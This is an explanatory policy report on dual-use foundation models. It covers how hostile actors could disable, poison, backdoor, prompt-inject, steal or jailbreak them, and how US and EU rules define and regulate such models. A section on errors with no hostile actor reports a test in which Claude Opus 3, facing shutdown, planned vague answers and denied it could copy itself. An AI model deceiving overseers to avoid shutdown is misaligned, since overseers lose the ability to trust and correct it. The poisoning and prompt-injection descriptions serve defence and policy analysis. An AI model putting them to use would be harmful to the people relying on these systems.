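# Dual-Use Foundation Models and the Risk That Hostile Actors Disable or Manipulate Them

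## What these models are and how a hostile actor could harm or use them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use or adapt for many tasks. Companies and governments use such models to write software, summarise documents and answer technical questions. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main platform for generative AI, has more than 1 million users and offers commercial models such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military-Specific AI Tools Aim to Ease Admin Workload*.

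The more capable of these models could also help someone do serious harm. A 2023 presidential order called them "dual-use foundation models". In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that their developers report to the government every quarter, partly because such models "can potentially be disabled or manipulated by hostile actors" (Federal Register, 2024). A hostile actor is a state, group, insider or company that may act against the people who rely on a model.

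### How a model reaches its users

Suppose a defence contractor wants to build a maintenance assistant. A mechanic types in a fault, and the assistant finds the right page of the manual, suggests a repair and checks whether the part is in stock. Similar projects exist. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting Meta's Llama model to aircraft maintenance documents. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes AIAM, a US Army tool that soldiers open on a phone, tablet or laptop.

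The contractor will start with a model that a commercial developer has already trained. Building a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research. The developer collected text from across the internet and ran the first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each time the model makes a mistake, the training software slightly adjusts the model weights, which are numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside the model. The weights determine what the model does, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

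Fine-tuning follows pre-training and is a shorter round of training on chosen examples. The developer uses it to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The contractor may fine-tune the model further on repair records.

Security depends a good deal on how the contractor gets the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Meta (2025) promotes Llama to defence customers on the ground that they can fine-tune it on secure data and run it on local devices, and EdgeRunner AI has built a laptop version that works offline. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model remotely, but the contractor has to protect it, and an attacker can download the same weights and study them for weaknesses.

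The model is one part of the finished product. The contractor connects it to the manuals, the stock database and a login page, and may add a filter for harmful requests. Col. Cory Armstead told Lawrence that the Army's first attempts, which simply combined a publication with an AI model, produced many "hallucinations", or fabricated answers. The team reduced these errors by making the tool search the digitised manuals and draw its answers directly from the text. The team has digitised between 200 and 250 manuals so far, and about 4,000 users have given feedback. Such a system is deployed when people start using it for real work.

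### What "dual-use" means

The term "dual-use" comes from export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern the export of sensitive goods, software and technology. *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a section of those regulations, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. A typical example is a machine tool that can shape both car parts and missile parts. The regulations also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones.

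The 2023 order gave "dual-use" a different meaning. It applied the term to large models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. A model could meet this definition without having any military customers, and selling the maintenance assistant to an army would not by itself make the underlying model dual-use. Not every foundation model has such capabilities, according to the *Glossary* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency.

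### Four threats

A hostile actor could disable the contractor's model, manipulate its behaviour, steal its weights, or misuse it while it is working normally. These threats correspond closely to a classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: to interrupt the service, corrupt its output, obtain restricted information (including the weights), or get round the owner's limits on use. It also sorts attacks by the access they require: control of some of the training data, the ability to query the model, control of documents that the model will read, or control of the model itself.

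Sorting attacks by goal is sensible because one technique can serve several goals. But the classification covers only attacks that exploit the statistical workings of machine learning. A stolen password or a cancelled contract can do the same damage, so a security rule has to consider them too.

### Disabling the model

An attacker can disable an assistant by making it stop answering or answer too slowly to be useful. Such attacks will usually come after deployment. A state's hackers or a criminal gang could take down the vendor's servers or cut the connection to them. With less access, an ordinary user can send queries that force the model into heavy computation, and someone who controls a document that the assistant reads can plant text in it that disrupts the work. An attacker who can alter the training data can act much earlier, by corrupting enough of it that the model performs badly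 for everyone.

The vendor could also disable the assistant by closing the contractor's account. People disagree about whether this makes the vendor a hostile actor. A company may withdraw a service for commercial, legal or ethical reasons without wishing its customer harm, but the mechanics still lose the assistant.

How bad this is depends on what the mechanics can fall back on. In the Army's scheme, as Chmielewski (2026) describes it in *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers*, a request goes to a human specialist on call if the AI tool cannot solve the problem, and someone travels to the unit if remote help fails. A planned feature for combat would send requests straight to the specialist. This arrangement is good if only the model fails, but soldiers send these requests through the same platform, so an attack that took down the whole platform would also cut off this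 route to the specialists.

### Manipulating its behaviour

A manipulated assistant is dangerous because it keeps working. It might give the wrong tightening force for the wheel bolts of one type of truck and answer everything else correctly. Manipulating a model and disabling it are both forms of tampering, which means changing, disabling or subverting a model or the system around it.

Some of this tampering happens during training. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen material in the training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers, because developers gather much of their data from public websites. Vassilev and colleagues note that when a dataset consists of a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour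 that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is the designation of one truck, tests on other vehicles will not reveal it.

An insider at the developer could plant a backdoor directly, and so could anyone who offers a tampered-with model for download. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training, so the contractor cannot assume that its own training has removed any backdoor.

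After deployment, the main route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads to make it act against its user's wishes. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so a line of text in a parts supplier's PDF can act as a command. The attacker needs control of only one document, so a supplier, a disgruntled clerk or an outsider who can edit a web page that the model reads could use this method.

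An attack can do more damage when the assistant is allowed to do more. A mechanic can compare advice on a screen with the manual, but if the assistant can also order parts or change repair records, a planted instruction may take effect before anyone has read it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a defence that does not depend on detecting the attack, which is to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the rest of the system to limit what its output can do.

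### Stealing the weights

Theft does not change the assistant, so the mechanics notice nothing, but the thief has a copy of the model. The likely thieves are a foreign intelligence service, a competitor or an employee. They can act at any time from the first training run onwards, wherever a copy is stored. They need access to the developer's computers, or to a person who has that access.

Sending queries to the model is a much weaker method. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that queries cannot extract an exact copy of a model, and that even rebuilding an equivalent one requires too much computation in general. But queries to commercial language models have revealed details of their internal dimensions and one layer of their weights. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training its own model on the first model's answers, a method called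 distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 such examples.

Stealing a model's weights is often a step towards attacking or misusing the model. An attacker who has the weights can search at leisure for inputs that make the model fail, then try them on the contractor's assistant. The attacker can also train the model to stop refusing requests. If the contractor started from published weights, the original model holds no secret worth stealing, but the contractor's version might, because it was trained on military repair records and attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model.

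### Misusing a working model

Misuse means using a working model to do harm. For example, a hostile actor could have the contractor's chosen model find a flaw in a fuel depot's control software and write code that exploits it. The victims are the people who depend on the depot, who may never have used an AI model.

After release, any customer of the vendor could try to use the model for harm, and so could anyone with a downloaded or stolen copy. A customer with query access must usually get past the developer's restrictions, for instance with a "jailbreak", a prompt written to overcome the model's refusals. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The usual measure of the danger is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available help. A model that repeats what a search engine would find provides little uplift.

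Protecting against one threat can make another worse. When a model's weights are published, a contractor can keep running it even if the vendor cuts off service, but hostile actors can run it too, and the vendor can't stop them.

### Errors with no hostile actor

A wrong figure for the wheel bolts may be an accident. The manual may contain a misprint. Chmielewski reports that the Army's team now runs a dashboard to identify errors and omissions in the manuals, some of them decades old. The same article credits human oversight with keeping the tool "100 percent accurate", which can only mean that it reproduces the manuals faithfully, mistakes included. Or the model may have invented the figure, as the Army's early versions often did. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such accidental flaws from their classification of attacks.

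A model can also misbehave in ways that look deliberate, such as giving deceptive answers, even when no outsider has interfered with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a test of the model Claude Opus 3, in which researchers told it to defend its goal at all costs and then showed it messages suggesting that it would be shut down and replaced. The model's written reasoning ended with a plan to be vague, and its reply denied that it could copy itself. The researchers had set up the situation to see what would happen, so the test does not show how often a maintenance assistant would do anything similar.

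The mechanic sees the same wrong figure in every case, but the remedies differ. Reliability tests will catch many accidents but may miss a backdoor that has not been triggered. Protecting the weights does not correct a misprint. In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed reliability, resistance to cyberattack and a limited risk of misuse as separate aims of its proposal.

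### Emergency-based rules

A US agency normally regulates under a statute that Congress wrote for the purpose. It publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues the final rule. An emergency-based rule rests on wartime, emergency or urgent security powers in place of that statute or that procedure. "Emergency" can mean any of three things here:

- A declared national emergency. The president's declaration unlocks special powers, such as those over foreign trade and payments in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. These can serve quite routine ends. When the old export-control statute lapsed, presidents used the act to keep the export regulations in force, according to an older text of those regulations in the *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*. Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018.
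- A standing defence power, which needs no declaration. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to supply information about whether US industry can support the national defence, in peacetime as well as in war. The 2024 proposal relied on this power, and the Commerce Department still gave the public a month to comment.
- An urgency exception to normal procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act an agency may skip the draft and the comments if it has "good cause", for example because delay would itself do harm. The exception saves time but confers no new power, so the agency must still find its authority in some other law.

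### Questions to ask of each rule

Two rules that both invoke national security may have little else in common. These questions bring out the differences:

- Who is the feared actor? A foreign intelligence service, an insider and the vendor itself have different kinds of access, and a rule that stops one may not hinder the others.
- What harm does the government fear? It may be one of the four threats, or it may be an accident that officials describe in the language of attack.
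- What evidence did the government have when it made the rule? An incident involving the product is stronger ground than a laboratory demonstration, and a demonstration is stronger than a possibility in principle. Evidence that appeared afterwards may show that officials guessed well, but they did not have it when they decided.
- What power did the government use? A declared emergency, a standing defence power and an ordinary statute each have their own limits.
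- What procedure did it skip? The answer may be public comment, a hearing for the company concerned, or nothing at all.
- How could the rule end? It may carry an expiry date, a court may strike it down, a later president may revoke it, or the company may be able to cure the problem. Without a workable way out, a rule can outlast the danger that prompted it.

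## How governments define the models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined the term "dual-use foundation model" in October 2023. The Commerce Department based its 2024 reporting proposal on that definition. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but three US states have since adopted its main numerical threshold. The European Union uses a lower threshold and different terms.

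A government can sort models by what they can do or by how much computing went into training them. The 2023 order did both. The state laws that followed rely on computing alone, and the EU combines the two.

### The 2023 definition

The White House's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, requires a model to meet five conditions to count as a dual-use foundation model.

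- Broad data. The training material has to range widely. A model trained only on chest X-rays would fail this condition.
- Self-supervision. In this kind of training the data themselves supply the right answers, as when a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so nobody has to label anything. The order requires this only "generally", which leaves room for other training methods alongside it.
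- Size. The model must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters are the numbers that the previous section called weights. The order gives no exact minimum, but a model with 8 billion parameters falls outside the definition however dangerous it is.
- Wide applicability. The model must be useful in many different contexts.
- High performance at dangerous tasks. The model performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

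Most large language models meet the first four conditions, so whether one qualifies depends almost entirely on the fifth. That condition is also the vaguest, because the order sets no numerical thresholds for "high", "serious" or "easily". Someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies.

The definition also covers models whose developers have added technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting the unsafe capabilities. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent, but refuses to, is still a dual-use foundation model. This is reasonable, because jailbreaks and fine-tuning can both defeat refusals. But it means the definition describes the worst a determined person could get out of a model, which may be far from what an ordinary customer sees.

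The order gives three examples of serious risk. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a criterion close to a test of uplift. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

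The weapons and cyberattack examples involve someone who wants a weapon or access to a computer, but a model could evade human control without any hostile actor. A model that concealed its actions from its developer would qualify even if all its users meant well. Claude Opus 3 showed this kind of worrying behaviour in the test described earlier, when it denied that it could copy itself. In 2024 the Commerce Department wrote about hostile actors disabling or manipulating these models, a danger that the definition does not mention.

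The definition fits that danger rather loosely, because it selects models by the harm they could help to cause, not by how many people depend on them. If the contractor's maintenance assistant ran on a small model that was no use for weapons or hacking, a saboteur could still injure soldiers by changing its figures for wheel bolts, but the model would not count as a dual-use foundation model. A very capable model would count even if nobody had yet put it to use. In practice the most capable models also tend to have the most users, so the two groups overlap, but a rule aimed at sabotage would ideally take direct account of how many people depend on a model.

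### The interim thresholds

A company cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. President Biden therefore ordered the Commerce Secretary to set, and regularly update, technical conditions for which models developers had to report. Until the Secretary set them, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The order counted operations on both whole numbers and numbers with a fractional part, so developers could not avoid reporting by changing the number format.

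The same part of the order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because chips never reach their theoretical maximum.

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason, but its drafters presumably thought that a specialised biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. Such a model may have only a few billion parameters and be useless outside biology, and it would then fail two of the five conditions in the definition. The interim test still applied to "any model" above the threshold, so for reporting purposes the numbers had in effect replaced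 the definition.

President Biden's 2023 order also used the 10^26 figure under emergency powers, relying on the national emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. The order told the Commerce Department to propose that US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Until the department wrote a better test, the order treated a model as potentially useful for cyberattacks if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster of the size just described.

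### The European Union

The EU's AI Act starts from a broader class. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems (reproduced in *Article 51*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Relying heavily on that exclusion is risky for companies, because the Act may still cover models that a developer never releases publicly, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

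Some of these models belong to a stricter class, general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". According to SpringLex's *Article 51*, the risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the models. This definition is closer to the worry about sabotage than the American one, because a flaw planted in a widely used model would spread through the same chain.

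It is still hard to tell from those words alone whether a given model qualifies. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold than as a proxy for what nobody yet knows about these models. The Act deals with this by adding a numerical threshold and two ways to override it. Under *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official text with amendments up to July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold mainly determines who has to make the argument. A developer whose model exceeds it can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The European Commission, the EU's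 executive, can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

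### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

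Nothing in this definition refers to danger. A feeble model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model, and an alarming one that took 5 × 10^25 is not. Danger enters later, when the law tells developers what to do about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways, which resemble the examples in the 2023 order but differ in some details:

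- Weapons. The model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The 2023 order asked instead whether a model lowers the barrier for non-experts.
- Crimes without human oversight. The model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision. A criminal who closely directs a model through each step of a cyberattack seems to fall outside this wording, although the 2023 order would have covered a model that made such attacks possible.
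- Loss of control. The model evades the control of its developer or user. As in the 2023 order, no hostile actor is necessary.

The law's definition of risk includes the idea of uplift, because it excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

Tampering receives less attention. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. Accessing, modifying or stealing the weights without authorisation is a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury.

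New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the earlier text could also cover smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a final version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead uses California's definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk almost word for word, along with the $500 million revenue test.

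The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that date through a portal the state opened in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a law with the same 10^26 compute threshold and starting date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A Michigan bill uses spending thresholds instead of compute. The Reason Foundation reports that it would cover any organisation that spent at least $100 million over the past year and at least $5 million on one model.

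Each of these state laws applies to any developer whose models are available to users in that state. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that this covers effectively every major frontier developer in the world. The laws may not last, as Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that by June, Congress had stalled on a federal law while the states went ahead.

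### Working out which models qualify

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a piece of text, typically a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

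A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations to train. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26.

| Threshold | 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10^25) | 1 trillion parameters (1.2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10^25 | Above | Above |
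| 2023 US order, general models: 10^26 | Below | Above |
| 2023 US order, mainly biological sequences: 10^23 | Does not apply to a general text model | Does not apply to a general text model |
| California, New York and Illinois: 10^26 | Below | Above |

The smaller model is more than three times the European threshold and only about a third of the American one. Its developer would have duties under EU law but, based on this model's size alone, none under California law.

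Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. If the trillion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below every general threshold in the table. The model would still have a trillion parameters, far more than the "tens of billions" in the 2023 definition.

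California and New York also count later training. They add the computation used in the original training run to that used in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The EU likewise refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. So if a developer spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make the result a frontier model. The contractor who fine-tunes somebody else's model on repair records probably does not become a frontier developer, because the California definition depends on how much computing power that person has used or intends to use.

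### Size against capability

Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it from the number of chips and the length of the run. California's legislators evidently value these qualities. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, and it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether other people can verify it.

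A capability test has three weaknesses as a way to define these models. Nobody can run it before a model exists, running it takes skill and time, and its negative results are less conclusive than its positive ones. Testers who get a model to design a working cyberattack have shown that it can, but those who fail may only have used the wrong prompts, and someone with better prompts may succeed a month later.

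But compute is a weak indicator of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, summarises criticism of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critics argued that the bill's compute threshold would become obsolete without a way to bring in other measures. They said it might capture routine models while missing smaller ones that had gained worrying abilities through more efficient training. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon became an example. A speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said it had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, and concluded that the EU should adjust its threshold and add tests of capability.

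Work done after the main training run further weakens the link between training compute and ability. The Army team described in the previous section reduced its assistant's errors by making it search the manuals, without further training the underlying model. Distillation, described earlier, can also transfer ability very cheaply from one model to another. Under the California law, the student model's own fine-tuning counts towards its compute total, but the statute's formula does not add the compute used to train the teacher.

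The number of large models keeps growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Crowell counts only a handful of models above the American threshold of 10^26 so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

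A submission in the Bundestag lobby register, the German parliament's record of lobbying, proposes raising the EU threshold to 10^26, calling the current one "too blunt". This would exempt many less capable models from the rules. But it would still miss efficient models that are dangerous at 5 × 10^24, and it would also exempt any that are dangerous at 5 × 10^25.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant for monitoring the most advanced models, it should rise as those models advance, because nobody knows what they will be able to do. California's annual review has this aim, since the department must advise how to keep the definition on models "at the frontier". A threshold meant to catch models that can help someone build a weapon should fall, because training a model with the same ability takes less compute over time. If the compute needed for a given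 ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and under 4 × 10^24 in three, which is below the EU threshold as well. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

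Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this criticism and still use compute as a first filter. It helps a government decide which developers to question before judging whether a model is dangerous. The EU's scheme works this way, since evidence about capability can bring in a model below the threshold or exempt one above it. Errors also matter less when the consequences are mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish their safety frameworks. Under such a rule, a company wrongly caught by a crude threshold has to write some documents it might otherwise have skipped. The same mistake would be much harder to defend if the rule banned the model or cut off its customers.

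This reply is persuasive for models that the filter catches by mistake, but weaker for those it misses. The EU can designate a dangerous model below its threshold if somebody notices the model and tests it. The California law provides no equivalent power and only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

The Trump administration has dropped the fixed compute threshold. According to Crowell, its 2026 order on voluntary testing leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Officials can therefore respond to a small but dangerous model as soon as they learn of it, but developers can no longer work out in advance whether their model will be covered.

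## The 2024 US reporting proposal and the Defense Production Act

On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposal to make developers of the largest AI models report to it every quarter. BIS justified the proposal in less than two pages of the Federal Register, writing in part that "Dual-use foundation models can potentially be disabled or manipulated by hostile actors". It added that the government would find it difficult to rely on a model without establishing that it was robust against such attacks.

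This is a buyer's worry. If the Army wants a maintenance assistant, it needs to know whether someone could corrupt the model underneath.

### Why BIS wanted the information

BIS started from the defence industry's use of AI. Manufacturers already used it to make aircraft and missile launchers more accurate, to remove noise from satellite and radar signals, and to detect cyberattacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve these products further. Other countries were building such models into their own defences, so American suppliers would have to do the same to remain competitive. The bureau then gave four reasons for collecting information:

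- Availability. The government had to make sure that defence companies could get these models. It wanted to know how many US companies were developing them, or had the hardware to do so, in order to decide whether to stimulate development.
- Reliability. Unpredictable behaviour in military equipment could injure or kill people. The government wanted to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they tested them.
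- Vulnerability to cyberattack. This is where the sentence about hostile actors appears. The government wanted details of each developer's cybersecurity so that it could judge which models were secure enough for defence products.
- Hostile use. Foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons. The government wanted to see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

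Military customers care whether a model is available, reliable and secure against attack. Hostile use is a wider problem, because a homemade biological weapon could harm people outside the defence industry.

BIS cited no incident in which someone had disabled or manipulated a model. Its footnotes refer to six web pages from companies such as Northrop Grumman and IBM about the military and cybersecurity uses of AI, and to one count of large models by the research group Epoch AI. None concerns an attack on a model. The proposal therefore relied on a possibility in principle, the weakest of the three kinds of evidence distinguished earlier. BIS could have cited stronger evidence. In January 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also part of the Commerce Department, had published an earlier edition of its classification of attacks, covering research on data poisoning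 and prompt injection.

### What companies would have had to report

The proposal would have required a report for training any AI model with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have required one for acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. A developer could not have avoided reporting by showing that its model was harmless. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

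A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach the training threshold in about 11.6 days. At 40% of its theoretical capacity, it would need about 29 days. A company could start and finish a training run of this size between two quarterly reports, so a rule that covered only past activity would often have informed the government too late. BIS dealt with this by also asking companies about their plans for the next six months.

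Under the proposed timetable, a company would email BIS by 15 April with a list of the qualifying activities it planned up to 15 October. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to resubmit them. It would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification, although it could ask for longer. The next notice would be due on 15 July. A company that no longer had any qualifying activities would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

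The questions had to cover these topics:

- current and planned training, including physical and cybersecurity measures to protect the integrity of the training process against "sophisticated threats";
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response;
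- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

BIS could also ask about other matters, but the listed topics only partly match the sentence about hostile actors. Questions about the integrity of training would help the government judge the risk of data poisoning or of a backdoor planted by an insider, and questions about the weights would help it judge the risk of theft and tampering. The red-team tests that BIS singled out mostly concerned misuse or loss of control. They covered help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A model could do well on all of them and still follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF.

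The listed topics also did not expressly include past attacks. BIS could have asked about them under the last heading, but from the required topics the government would have learned more about companies' defences than about how often anyone had tried to breach them.

The proposal set no security standard and did not prohibit any model. It would have required companies to report the results of red-team tests, but not to carry out the tests. BIS would have kept the reports confidential, so a contractor choosing a model for its maintenance assistant would not have seen them. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company developing its models in China would not have had to report.

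BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks' work for one employee.

### The legal basis

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), three of its original seven titles remain:

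- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and give them priority.
- Title III lets the president pay for more production through loans, grants and purchase commitments.
- Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to obtain information from businesses.

Under Title I, the government could make the developer of the maintenance assistant accept the Army's order and serve the Army ahead of other customers. (In 2026, officials threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, as a later section describes.) Under Title III, the government could fund an expansion of the developer's capacity. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III funding for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*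 (2026).

BIS relied on section 705, which is in Title VII. The section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's discretion, for enforcing or administering the Act. Congress specified that the power covers gathering information for studies of how well US industry can support the national defence. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012, which passed it on to BIS. Under section 705 the government could ask a developer how it guards its weights, but could not order it to guard them better.

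The president can use Section 705 without declaring an emergency or finding that there is a war, a shortage or an attack. Title I does not require a declared emergency either, although the president must find that a material is scarce and essential before controlling its distribution. A pending bill would let the president prioritise contracts under Title I only during declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

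The 2023 order's scheme for cloud companies to report foreign customers did need a declared emergency, because it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president can use that act only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

The declared emergency behind the cloud scheme did not mean that the evidence about AI was better, however. President Obama declared it in 2015 over hacking in general, years before companies sold large language models to the public. Later presidents can use a declaration that broad against dangers that nobody had in mind at the time.

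### Is this a proper use of a wartime law?

Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the Act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He says that administrations of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Presidents have recently used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula and to support clean energy. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reports that the president has determined that shortfalls in energy production are a risk to national defence. One bill in Congress would add housing to the definition of national defence.

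Critics saw the 2024 proposal as general AI regulation presented as a survey of military suppliers. BIS gave them some support when it announced the proposal and called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposal contained no such standards, so either BIS was exaggerating what reports could achieve or it expected stricter rules to follow.

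Defenders can answer that Congress itself wrote the Act's broad definition of "national defense", which includes military and energy production, homeland security, space and directly related activities. Congress also gave the president wide discretion over what information to collect. Grabow's complaint about subsidies barely applies to section 705, which doesn't give companies any money.

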